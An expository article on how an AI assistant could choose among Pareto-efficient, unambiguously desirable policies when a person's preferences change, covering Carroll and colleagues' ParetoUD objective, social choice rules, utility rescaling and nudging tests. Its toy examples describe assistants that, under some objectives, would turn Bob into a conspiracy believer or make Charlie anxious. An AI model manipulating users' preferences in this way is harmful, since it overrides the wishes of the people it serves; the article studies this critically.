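# Choosing among Pareto-efficient policies for a person's different selves: social choice rules and the comparison of utilities

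## Background: one person, several reward functions, and the option of doing nothing

People's preferences change, and an assistant that acts for someone over months or years can change them further. Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly treated each person as having one fixed set of preferences, which a system should learn and then satisfy. If a person's preferences differ over time, someone still has to decide which of them the system should satisfy.

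Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. There are reasons for the assistant to follow her first instruction and reasons to respect her present wishes. If its training rewarded it for Alice's eventual satisfaction, it may instead have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to a diet. Alice would then end up sincerely content, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified by the outcome.

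So the assistant faces several Alices, or several *selves*, where a self is a person with one particular set of preferences. Weighing their wishes looks much like weighing the wishes of different people, which economists and political theorists have long studied. But here the assistant's conduct helps determine which selves come to exist.

### A model with changing rewards

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each such move, and higher numbers are better. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every possible situation, sometimes by a random draw. One policy can lead to many different histories, and its *expected total reward* is the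 probability-weighted average of the total reward in each history.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which replaces the single reward function with a family of them, written $R_\theta$. Each value of $\theta$, the *reward parameterisation*, picks out the reward function of one self. Like the state of the world, $\theta$ changes over time. At each step, the assistant's action affects the probabilities of both the next state and the next $\theta$, which is how the model represents influence on the person.

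In the model, $\theta$ covers everything in a person's state of mind that bears on how they would evaluate events, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A self's reward function is roughly what the best available learning technique would infer from a person in that state of mind. The set of all selves, $\Theta$, contains everyone the person could become under at least one policy, including selves that the chosen policy would never produce. The model also assumes that all these reward functions, and the way the person moves between them, are known. This is a strong assumption, but it separates the problem of finding out what the selves want from that of deciding between them.

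The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ for the self $\theta$, over $H$ steps, is

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\theta(1) + r_\theta(2) + \dots + r_\theta(H) \;\big|\; \pi\,\big],$$

where $r_\theta(t)$ is the number that the reward function $R_\theta$ attaches to the move made at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid \pi]$ is the average over the histories that $\pi$ can lead to. The $\theta$ is the same in every term of the sum. One and the same self scores every step, including the steps at which the person is somebody else. This may seem odd at first, but people do have preferences of this kind: someone can object strongly to a future in which they are happily under another's manipulation.

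Another example from the paper illustrates this with numbers. At each step, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob score a single step as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

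Suppose there are three steps. If the system does nothing throughout, ordinary Bob's total reward is 30 and believing Bob's is −300. If it shows conspiracy theories throughout, ordinary Bob's total is −300 and believing Bob's is 300. Ordinary Bob therefore prefers the first policy, and believing Bob prefers the second.

An alternative is to score each step only by the reward function Bob has at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100, because Bob is still his ordinary self, and the next two score 100 each, because by then he is a believer. The total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so a system that maximised this sum would convert him. Ordinary Bob objects to the entire course of events, but his objection counts only at the first step. If every self judged the entire course of events, his objection to the later steps would count too.

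Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best for every self, as here. Most readers will side with ordinary Bob and find the ambiguity easy to settle. The paper also has a companion example with exactly the same numbers, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her be. Tired Diana wants no nudges, while energised Diana always wants them, even at times when she is tired. Here many people would hesitate, or side with energised Diana, the self that the nudges bring about. Because the two cases have the same rewards and transitions, no formula that uses only those can select ordinary Bob's preferred policy in the first case and energised Diana's in the second.

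Following only the first self's preferences is also unsafe. In an example that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he led it. An assistant that followed only his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Including $\theta$ in the state and using a single, larger reward function doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide how that function scores a step on which the selves disagree.

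### Better than nothing, for every self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant. Some let the current self score each step, while others use the first self, the last self, or a self the designer has chosen as the right one. For seven of the eight, they find that the best policy can leave some self worse off than if the system had never existed. The eighth is their own proposal for avoiding this, and it starts from the more modest question of whether each self prefers the policy to having no system.

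"Nothing at all" needs a definition. The *inaction policy*, written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ (for "no operation"), is the policy of always doing nothing. It stands in for the world without the assistant, although what doing nothing amounts to can be debatable in practice. It does not freeze the person, whose preferences may go on changing by themselves. A self's *gain over inaction* is its expected total reward under a policy minus its expected total reward under the inaction policy:

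$$G_\theta(\pi) = EU_\theta(\pi) - EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if no self ranks it below the inaction policy, that is, if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

or, in terms of gains, if $G_\theta(\pi) \geq 0$ for every self. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if none of the parties would do better to walk away. They also present it as a generalisation of a rule of thumb that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges: the person should agree, both before and after, that the nudge did them good.

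The condition is strict. Each step on which the system shows Bob conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing lowers ordinary Bob's total by 110 (from 10 to −100) and raises believing Bob's by 200. Over $k$ such steps, ordinary Bob gains $-110k$ relative to inaction and believing Bob gains $200k$. Ordinary Bob loses for any $k$ above zero, so inaction is the only unambiguously desirable policy. That seems right for Bob, but Diana's example has the same numbers, so the condition also means that the trainer must never nudge her.

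Where there is more room for agreement, the condition has the opposite weakness and lets too much through. The inaction policy always satisfies it, and so may policies that help everyone a little when they could help everyone a lot. The second half of the proposal deals with these. A policy $\pi'$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ if it is at least as good for every self and better for one:

$$EU_\theta(\pi') \geq EU_\theta(\pi) \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta, \quad \text{and} \quad EU_\theta(\pi') > EU_\theta(\pi) \text{ for at least one } \theta.$$

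A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no available policy dominates it. An assistant that chooses a dominated policy passes up an improvement that no self would object to.

Neither condition can replace the other. In Bob's case, every policy is Pareto efficient, including the one that converts him, because any change in $k$ helps one Bob and hurts the other. Efficiency therefore rules out no policy, and only the comparison with inaction protects ordinary Bob.

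There is a small wrinkle in the definitions. The usual one, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on training AI models for several objectives at once, sets a policy against all the policies available. Carroll and colleagues set it only against the other unambiguously desirable ones. One might worry that a policy could win within the smaller group and still lose to something outside it, but this cannot happen. Let $\pi$ be unambiguously desirable, and suppose that some available policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then for every self

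$$EU_\theta(\pi') \geq EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where the first inequality holds because $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ and the second because $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable. So $\pi'$ is unambiguously desirable too, and it was inside the smaller group all along. It follows that a policy which is efficient among the unambiguously desirable ones is efficient among all policies.

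For much the same reason, some policy always meets both conditions. We can start from inaction and keep moving to a policy that dominates the current one until no such policy exists. Each move leaves every self at least as well off as before, so no self ends up worse off than under inaction. With finitely many policies, the moves must eventually stop, and the final policy meets both conditions. In Bob's case, no policy dominates inaction, so the final policy is inaction itself.

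### Taylor's two careers

Carroll and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an example in which an assistant can help Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can talk Taylor into either career, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. The example has one step and three selves: the current Taylor, the Taylor who has become a cook, and the Taylor who has become a teacher.

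| Self | Ranking of the three policies |
|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | cook and teacher tied, then inaction |
| Cook Taylor | cook, then teacher, then inaction |
| Teacher Taylor | teacher, then cook, then inaction |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because no policy is best for both the cook self and the teacher self. But all three selves rank inaction last, so encouraging Taylor to cook and encouraging Taylor to teach are both unambiguously desirable. Each dominates inaction, but neither dominates the other, because switching from one career to the other makes things worse for the self whose career is given up. Both careers meet the two conditions, so the conditions don't determine which one to encourage.

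The assistant still has to choose one option. The paper's objective accepts any policy that meets both conditions, so in effect it breaks the tie arbitrarily. An appendix suggests that it might be better to use a *social choice rule*, a procedure that selects an option based on the utilities or rankings of several parties. The aim would be to divide the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. The paper leaves this to future work, and notes that the advantage of requiring only efficiency is that it avoids assuming that different selves score events on the same scale.

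Elsewhere in the paper, they name some candidates from social choice theory. A utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the parties' utilities, a Nash rule their product, and a Rawlsian rule the utility of the worst-off party. The authors had made a preliminary attempt to apply such rules across the selves, and it seemed to them that the resulting systems would not necessarily influence people in more desirable ways than the objectives they had already examined. But they were considering these rules as complete objectives. A rule that only chooses among policies that already meet both conditions cannot leave any self worse off than inaction would, though it may have other faults.

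### An example with numbers

An arbitrary choice may seem harmless in Taylor's case, since the Taylor who is asking for help does not mind which career it is. It seems less harmless when the policies divide the benefits very differently between the selves. For example, a person might have two possible selves, and an assistant might have three policies besides inaction. Each self's entry for a policy is its gain over inaction, so if self 1 expects a total reward of 20 when the assistant does nothing and 32 under policy A, its entry for A is 12.

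| Policy | Gain of self 1 | Gain of self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are all unambiguously desirable, and each dominates inaction. Each step from A to B to C makes self 1 worse off and self 2 better off, so none of the three dominates another and all are Pareto efficient.

The assistant could also choose by lottery, for instance by tossing a coin at the outset to decide between A and C. Expected gains under a lottery are averages, so the coin toss gives self 1 an expected gain of 8.5 and self 2 an expected gain of 3.5. No lottery between A and C is at least as good as B for both selves. If A has probability $p$ and C has the rest, self 1 expects $5 + 7p$ and self 2 expects $5 - 3p$. To match the 8 that self 1 gets from B, $p$ must be at least 3/7, and self 2 then expects at most about 3.7, which is less than the 4 it gets from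 B. Adding some chance of inaction lowers both expected gains. A and C also remain efficient, because A gives self 1 more than any other policy does and C gives self 2 more than any other, so replacing either with a lottery would leave that self worse off. All three policies are therefore still efficient when lotteries are available. From here on, the choice is among A, B, C and inaction alone, unless lotteries are mentioned explicitly.

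Moving from B to A raises self 1's reward by 4 and lowers self 2's by 2. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a unit of reward for one self compares with a unit for the other, which the definitions so far don't specify.

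## Why Pareto efficiency needs no common scale of utility

The two conditions that Carroll and colleagues impose don't require comparing one self's utility with another's. Both depend only on whether a given self does at least as well under one policy as under another, judged by that self's rewards alone. Measuring one self's rewards in larger or smaller units doesn't change any of these results.

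### Rescaling one self's rewards

Suppose that someone rewrites the reward function of the self $\theta$, multiplying every reward by a positive number $a_\theta$ and then adding a constant $c_\theta$:

$$r'_\theta(t) = a_\theta\, r_\theta(t) + c_\theta.$$

The numbers $a_\theta$ and $c_\theta$ may differ from self to self. Over $H$ steps the constant enters the total $H$ times, so the expected total reward becomes

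$$EU'_\theta(\pi) = a_\theta\, EU_\theta(\pi) + H c_\theta.$$

Mathematicians call such a change a *positive affine transformation*. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, subtracting one new total from the other gives

$$EU'_\theta(\pi') - EU'_\theta(\pi) = a_\theta\,\big[EU_\theta(\pi') - EU_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

The constant cancels because both totals contain it. The multiplier is positive, so it can change the size of the difference but not its sign. Whether $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ depends only on the signs of these differences, so $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ after the change exactly when it did before, and the set of efficient policies stays the same. If $\pi$ is the inaction policy, the equation becomes $G'_\theta(\pi') = a_\theta\, G_\theta(\pi')$, so the set of unambiguously desirable policies also stays the same. These results hold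 for lotteries too, because their expected totals transform in the same way.

Adding a constant to the reward at each step is sure to preserve a self's ranking of policies only if every policy runs for the same number of steps. Carroll and colleagues fix $H$ in advance, so a constant of 1 per step adds exactly $H$ to every policy's total. This would no longer hold if the assistant could end the interaction early. Suppose one policy lasts two steps with a reward of 3 on each, and another lasts five steps with a reward of 1 on each. The totals are 6 and 5, so the self prefers the short policy. Adding 1 to every step changes the totals to 8 and 10, and the self now appears to prefer the long one. In that setting, a positive constant adds a preference for longer interactions instead of only changing the notation. A positive multiplier preserves the ranking whatever the lengths.

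Objectives that mix the selves' rewards lack this protection even when the length is fixed. Carroll and colleagues describe two selves and an assistant that can either influence the person or do nothing. On each step, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Their rewards differ only by a constant of 20, so the selves have the same preferences, and both want the assistant to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout gives the original self 15 and the influenced self 75. Influencing the person on the first two steps and then stopping gives them 5 and 65.

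An objective that scores each step by the self of the moment nevertheless favours influence. Influencing twice totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self scores the second and third steps, while doing nothing totals 15. Removing the constant of 20 from each of those two scores lowers the 45 to 5, and doing nothing then has the higher total. The added constant alone makes the objective favour influence, although both selves prefer doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that using this objective assumes that comparing rewards between selves is meaningful. Their own proposal rules out the influencing policy because doing nothing dominates it.

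### The example on a different scale

We can apply the same test to the three policies A, B and C, which give self 2 gains of 2, 4 and 5. If we measured self 2's rewards in units a tenth of the size, the gains would be 20, 40 and 50, but self 2 would still rank the policies, and all lotteries between them, in the same order. The table shows how this change affects the results of three social choice rules, with the highest figure for each rule in bold.

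| Policy and scale | Gain of self 1 | Gain of self 2 | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scale | 12 | 2 | **14** | 2 | 24 |
| B, original scale | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | **32** |
| C, original scale | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |
| A, self 2 multiplied by 10 | 12 | 20 | 32 | **12** | 240 |
| B, self 2 multiplied by 10 | 8 | 40 | 48 | 8 | **320** |
| C, self 2 multiplied by 10 | 5 | 50 | **55** | 5 | 250 |

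All three policies remain efficient, as they must. But the policy with the largest sum changes from A to C, and the policy with the largest minimum gain changes from C to A. Larger numbers give self 2 more weight in a sum. They also make self 2 look well off, so a rule that favors whichever self gains less shifts toward self 1.

If self 2's gains are multiplied by $k$, the sum of gains is largest under A when $k$ is below 2, under B when $k$ is between 2 and 3, and under C when $k$ is above 3. The minimum gain is largest under C when $k$ is below 1.25, under B when $k$ is between 1.25 and 4, and under A when $k$ is above 4. A designer who could choose the scale could therefore make either rule select any of the three policies.

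Multiplying self 2's gains by $k$ multiplies all three products by $k$, so their order doesn't change and B's product is the largest at every scale.

### What information a rule may use

Social choice theorists have turned this kind of test into a general requirement. They first decide which changes to the parties' utility functions preserve all the real information. A rule must then give the same result before and after any permitted change, because the change affects only how the utilities are written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares the permitted changes to switching between centimetres and inches. The more changes are permitted, the less information a rule can use.

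The encyclopedia and *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert 2004) distinguish several classes of permitted change, four of which matter most here. In the table, a self's utility for a policy is the self's expected total reward under that policy. Each row permits fewer changes than the row above, so any rule that passes in one row also passes in the rows below it.

| Permitted changes | What remains meaningful | Rules that first pass here |
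|---|---|---|
| Separate increasing: any change that preserves order, different for each self | Each self's ranking of the policies | Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, without lotteries |
| Separate affine: each self has its own multiplier and constant | Also the relative sizes of one self's gains and losses | The same two conditions with lotteries; largest product of gains |
| Common unit: one multiplier for all selves, separate constants | Also whether one self's gain is larger than another's | Largest sum; largest minimum gain |
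| Fully common scale: one multiplier and one constant for all selves | Also whether one self's level is higher than another's | Highest total for the worst-off self |

Applying a separate increasing transformation to each self's utilities preserves only that self's ranking of the policies. Self 2's gains of 2, 4 and 5 from A, B and C could become 2, 2.1 and 5, and still none of the three would dominate another. Once lotteries are available, though, such a change can alter which policies are efficient. B would now give the two selves only 8 and 2.1, so the coin toss between A and C, with expected gains of 8.5 and 3.5, would dominate it. The new numbers describe a self with different preferences about risk, for whom B is hardly better than A.

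For parties who face lotteries, the separate affine class is the natural starting point. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function can represent them by its expected values. The preferences determine that function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) describe this as the root of the difficulty with comparing utilities between people, a comparison that the mainstream view in social choice theory rules out. Utility differences within one self can still be compared. For self 2, the step from A to C is one and a half times as large as the step from A to B on any affine scale.

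Ranking policies by the product of gains requires a cardinal scale for each self's utility, but not a common scale across selves. Squaring self 1's gains preserves their order and leaves inaction at zero, but it changes the three products to 288, 256 and 125, which moves A ahead of B. Multiplying each self's utilities by a different positive number doesn't change the ranking. Neither does adding a different constant to each self's utilities, because the constant cancels when we subtract the inaction payoff.

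Ranking policies by the sum of the selves' utilities requires a common unit. If every self's utility is multiplied by the same $a$ and has its own constant added, the difference between any two policies' sums is multiplied by $a$, and the constants cancel. Summing gains over inaction gives the same ranking as summing total utilities, because it subtracts the same inaction payoffs from every policy's sum.

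Subtracting the inaction payoff can change which policy is chosen by a rule that protects the worst-off self. Self 1 expects 20 from inaction, so its totals under A, B and C are 32, 28 and 25. If self 2 expects 40 from inaction, its totals are 42, 44 and 45. Self 1 then has the lower total under every policy, and the rule that maximises the lowest total selects A. Subtracting 40 from all of self 2's totals leaves its preferences unchanged but reduces the totals to 2, 4 and 5. Self 2 now has the lower total under every policy, and the rule selects C. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing which self is worse off in absolute terms. It does not require a common unit, since Blackorby and Bossert show that the rule's choice stays the same under any increasing change to the utility scale, even one that stretches it unevenly, as long as the change is the same for everyone.

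A rule that maximises the smallest *gain* over inaction selects C in both cases, because a constant added to a self's totals is also added to its inaction payoff and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The rule therefore does not require comparing levels of utility between selves. It still requires a common unit, because multiplying a self's utilities also multiplies its gains, as the change from C to A in the earlier table showed.

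### From Robbins to the Arrow–Sen theorem

The Pareto criterion owes much of its standing in economics to doubts about whether anyone can compare different people's utilities. In works of 1932 and 1938, the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no one can see into another person's mind, so comparing two people's utilities is unscientific. Most economists came to agree, as Ng recounts in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Around the same time, they stopped treating utility as an amount of satisfaction and began using it only to record the order of a person's preferences. They could still use Pareto optimality, because checking whether someone could gain without anyone losing does not require comparing utilities between people.

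Ng, who thinks economists should compare different people's utilities, objects that refusing to do so left them unable to judge most public decisions, because nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others. Without comparisons, Ng points out, an economist could not even condemn a change that made a few very rich people slightly richer and most others much poorer.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed how little the permitted information can support. He asked for a rule that ranks all the options for a group, and laid down conditions for it. Restated for utility functions, they are these:

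- The rule works for every possible combination of utility functions.
- Its ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options it puts one above the other or declares a tie.
- If every party prefers one option to another, the ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on the parties' utilities for those two.
- No party is a dictator, that is, someone whose preference between any two options always prevails.

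With three or more options and only the parties' separate rankings to work from, no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that this remains true when strengths of preference are added in the form of cardinal utilities. Each party's utility scale is then fixed up to a separate affine change.

Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof that the extra information is useless here. Independence lets a rule look at only two options at a time, which means two numbers for each party. Take any increasing change, and suppose that it sends a party's utilities $u$ and $v$ to $\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi(v)$. There is always an affine change that does the same to those two numbers, with the multiplier

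$$a = \frac{\varphi(v) - \varphi(u)}{v - u}$$

and the constant $b = \varphi(u) - a u$. On a graph, this is the straight line through two points. A rule that gives the same answer after every separate affine change must therefore also give the same answer after every separate increasing change. The strengths of preference have dropped out, and Arrow's original theorem applies.

Blackorby and Bossert also assume that two options rank equally if they give every party the same utilities. A rule can then depend only on the list of utilities that each option provides. The gains in the example can serve as such lists. Self 1 prefers A to C, and self 2 prefers C to A. Changing each self's scale separately can turn the lists for A and C into any other pair on which self 1 prefers the first and self 2 the second. With only two selves, the rule must therefore settle all such conflicts the same way,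 always for self 1, always for self 2, or always as a tie.

A conflict between the selves cannot result in a tie. If a further policy, D, gave each self 4, self 1 would prefer A to D and self 2 would prefer D to A, so A and D would tie, just as A and C would. By transitivity, C and D would then tie as well, although both selves prefer C to D. The only remaining possibility is that the same self wins every conflict, which makes that self a dictator.

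This argument doesn't rule out the Pareto criterion, because the criterion doesn't produce a complete ranking. It ranks C above D but leaves A unranked against both, which is different from ranking A equal to both.

### How the inaction payoffs help

The product of gains ranks A, B and C, favours neither self, and passes the test of separate affine changes. It can do all three because it violates independence by using a third option, inaction, to rank A against B.

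The running example shows the violation. When self 1's payoff from inaction is 20, B has a larger product of gains than A. If that payoff were 25, self 1's totals of 32 under A and 28 under B would give gains of only 7 and 3. With self 2's numbers unchanged, the products would be 14 for A and 12 for B, so A would rank higher. The ranking reverses even though neither self's utility for A or B has changed.

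A change of scale can make the gap between two totals any size, but when inaction is included as a third option, the ratio of two gains over inaction is the same on every scale. Self 1 gains 1.5 times as much from A as from B, and self 2 gains half as much. The product rule multiplies these ratios and chooses B, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1. John Nash derived the rule from axioms about bargaining, in which the inaction payoff corresponds to what each side gets if the talks fail.

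Whether a product-type rule violates independence depends partly on whether its inputs are gains over inaction or total utilities. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, considers utility functions that have a fixed zero and take only positive values, so each party's scale can be multiplied by a constant but not shifted by one. In that setting, product-type rules satisfy independence and Arrow's requirements of unanimity and non-dictatorship without a common unit. If the inputs are gains, and the zero of each gain is a fact about the self, ranking A against B requires only the four gains from those policies. The rule then satisfies independence, but constants can no longer be added to the inputs. If the inputs are totals, the rule also needs the payoffs from inaction, so it violates independence.

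Baccelli also disputes that such rules avoid comparison altogether. Ratios of gains have no unit, so self 1's ratio is comparable with self 2's, and the product rule compares them when it weighs an increase of a half for one self against a loss of a half for the other. The rule treats equal proportional changes in the two selves' gains as equally important, though it does not assume that a unit of reward means as much to one self as to the other. Pareto efficiency requires neither assumption.

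## The case for stopping at Pareto efficiency

Carroll and colleagues call their objective ParetoUD, for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. They designed it to avoid having to decide which ways of influencing a person are legitimate, a question that is very hard to answer in general. People use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots because they want to change, so influence may be the main benefit of such systems. Several of the objectives they compare with ParetoUD are meant to prevent influence altogether, whereas ParetoUD permits any influence that leaves every self at least as well off as inaction would, by that self's own standards. The designer doesn't need a theory of legitimate influence or a way to weigh one self's rewards against another's.

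This protects only each self's expected total, although the paper describes it as a guarantee against harm to any self. If a policy gives some self an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8, that self's expected gain is 1, so it counts as no worse off even though it will lose 8 half the time.

### One formula for both conditions

For cases where the selves can be listed one by one, an appendix writes the two conditions as a single maximisation problem:

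$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathrm{PE}(\pi) + \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{I}\big(EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big)$$

The first term, $\mathrm{PE}(\pi)$, is 1 if the policy is Pareto efficient and 0 if it isn't. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the selves that do at least as well as under inaction. Taylor has three selves, so the highest possible score is 4. Encouraging either career scores 4, while inaction scores 3 because it isn't efficient.

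Many contented selves cannot outvote one who suffers, even though the sum looks like a vote. Some policy always meets both conditions and so gets the highest possible score, and a policy that harms even one self scores lower. The formula doesn't use the sizes of the gains and losses, so it needs no common scale.

This protection depends on finding the true maximum. With three selves, an efficient policy that was ruinous for one of them would score 3, the same as doing nothing, which is inefficient, and a search that stopped one point short of the maximum could return either. Carroll and colleagues expect ParetoUD to be among the hardest of their eight objectives to optimise. They add that few people may want to use it in practice because it is so cautious.

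### What ParetoUD selects in five examples

ParetoUD selects inaction in Bob's case because every exposure to conspiracy theories lowers ordinary Bob's utility by 110. Neither changing the timing nor randomizing avoids the loss, since even a 1% probability of a single exposure lowers his expected utility by 1.1. Believing Bob gains more per exposure than ordinary Bob loses, but ParetoUD gives that no weight. An objective that uses only the final self's scores would convert Bob even if there were only one step, because the believer it creates scores that step at 100, while ordinary Bob scores being left alone at 10.

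The paper works out the best policy under each objective for five examples and labels each result desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. These are the results for ParetoUD.

| Example | What the assistant could do | What ParetoUD selects | The authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Turn Bob into a believer | Inaction | Desirable |
| Reluctant poet | Push a man into a poet's life that he would dislike | Inaction | Desirable |
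| Clickbait | Show a user news, or clickbait that disillusions them | News | Desirable |
| Personal trainer | Nudge tired Diana to work out | Inaction | Roughly desirable |
| Dehydration | Make Charlie anxious so that he drinks more water | Moderate influence | Hard to assess |

In the clickbait example, news is the default because Carroll and colleagues expect that a site ranking items by users' votes would show it, though they call this choice of baseline somewhat arbitrary. ParetoUD therefore selects the default in four of the five examples.

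None of its choices were labeled "undesirable", while six of the other seven objectives made at least one choice that was. The remaining objective forbids any change to how the person's preferences would have developed without the assistant, and always selects the default. These are toy problems built to show how objectives can fail, and the paper says that readers may disagree with its labels.

Charlie's example is the only one in which ParetoUD selects a policy that influences the person. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three or four units. ParetoUD selects the policy that gets him to aim for three. He then drinks two, as the original Charlie wanted, and the original Charlie's score for a step rises from −1 to 0.

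The anxious Charlie scores the same intake at −5, partly because he misses his new target and partly because worrying itself lowers his score. He still counts as better off than under inaction, because by his standards drinking only one unit would be worse. Since the self who does the scoring is the one who worries, worrying lowers his score for every policy, including inaction, by the same amount and cancels out of the comparison. ParetoUD therefore doesn't count the fact that Charlie would have worried less if the assistant had left him alone.

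### Individual rationality and tests for nudges

The comparison with inaction is based on the game-theoretic idea of individual rationality, which economists also call a participation constraint. A buyer who values a painting at £100 won't join a sale in which he expects to pay £120. The buyer can enforce this constraint himself by staying away. A person's different selves can't, so the designer has to apply it for them. Ordinary Bob has no way to leave once the assistant has made him a believer, and a self that the chosen policy never brings about cannot object at all.

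The condition also resembles a test for *nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so as to steer people without removing any option, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, held that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes this to mean that people would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without bias.

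This test is hard to apply when a nudge changes what people value. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, puts such cases in a separate category, along with cases in which people would be content with the results of several different nudges. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics see changing preferences as a serious obstacle to nudging. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test has no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way.

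To illustrate the problem, Pettigrew describes two people deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers measure how much each self values each life.

| Self | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the government nudges the happy parent into adopting. The parent will be glad afterwards, but only because adopting has changed their values. A natural remedy is to require the person's approval both before and after adopting. The nudge fails this test because the earlier self prefers a child-free life by 12 to 8.

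Unambiguous desirability extends this before-and-after condition from a single nudge to a policy with many steps, and from two selves to every self that some policy could produce. It also drops the requirement of ideal reasoning. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method could remove all of a person's biases and passing moods, so their model allows a self's rewards to include these biases and moods. A self that is craving something can therefore block a policy just as a clear-headed self can.

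Pettigrew rejects the simple before-and-after condition because of the case of the unhappy parent. Both selves prefer life as a parent, the earlier by 8 and the later by 4, so a nudge towards adoption satisfies the condition and would also count as unambiguously desirable. Yet it moves the person from a life they would value at 120 to one they would value at 12. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

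His solution still requires approval at both times, but he bases that approval on *global utilities*. A person's global utility for an outcome is a weighted average of the values that their selves in that outcome assign to it. Suppose that before the decision the person gives a weight of 3/4 to their present self and 1/4 to their future self. For the unhappy parent, adopting then scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99,$$

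which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38,$$

against 12 for staying child-free, and the nudge passes. Unambiguous desirability gives the opposite answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues mention in a footnote that Pettigrew's condition concerns global utilities, but their own condition matches the simpler version that he rejects.

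Pettigrew's averages require the different selves' utilities to be on a common scale. Dividing the happy parent's later values by 16 turns 4 and 128 into 0.25 and 8 and leaves that self's preferences unchanged. But it lowers the average for adopting from 38 to 8, below the 12 for staying child-free, so the nudge now fails.

To protect the unhappy parent, Pettigrew has to compare how well off the two selves are. Carroll and colleagues refuse to make that comparison in their example of the reverse situation, where both selves want the assistant to do nothing but one scores everything 20 points higher. They think the assistant should respect the wish both selves share instead of turning the person into the self with the higher scores. The same reasoning seems to commit them to allowing the unhappy parent's nudge. Many readers will find that hard to accept, and Charlie's anxiety raises the same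 difficulty.

### Doubts about the alternatives

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is definitively correct for a person whose preferences change. They point out that people still help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that settles every conflict. If the aim is acceptability, there is less reason to look for a rule that picks a single best policy.

Carroll and colleagues also object specifically to some of the alternatives, including *minimax regret*, which researchers have used for agents that are uncertain about the true reward function. A self's regret under a policy is the best expected total it could have had minus the one it gets. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Carroll and colleagues object that the rule requires comparing regrets across selves, and that someone could always set the comparison to favour manipulation.

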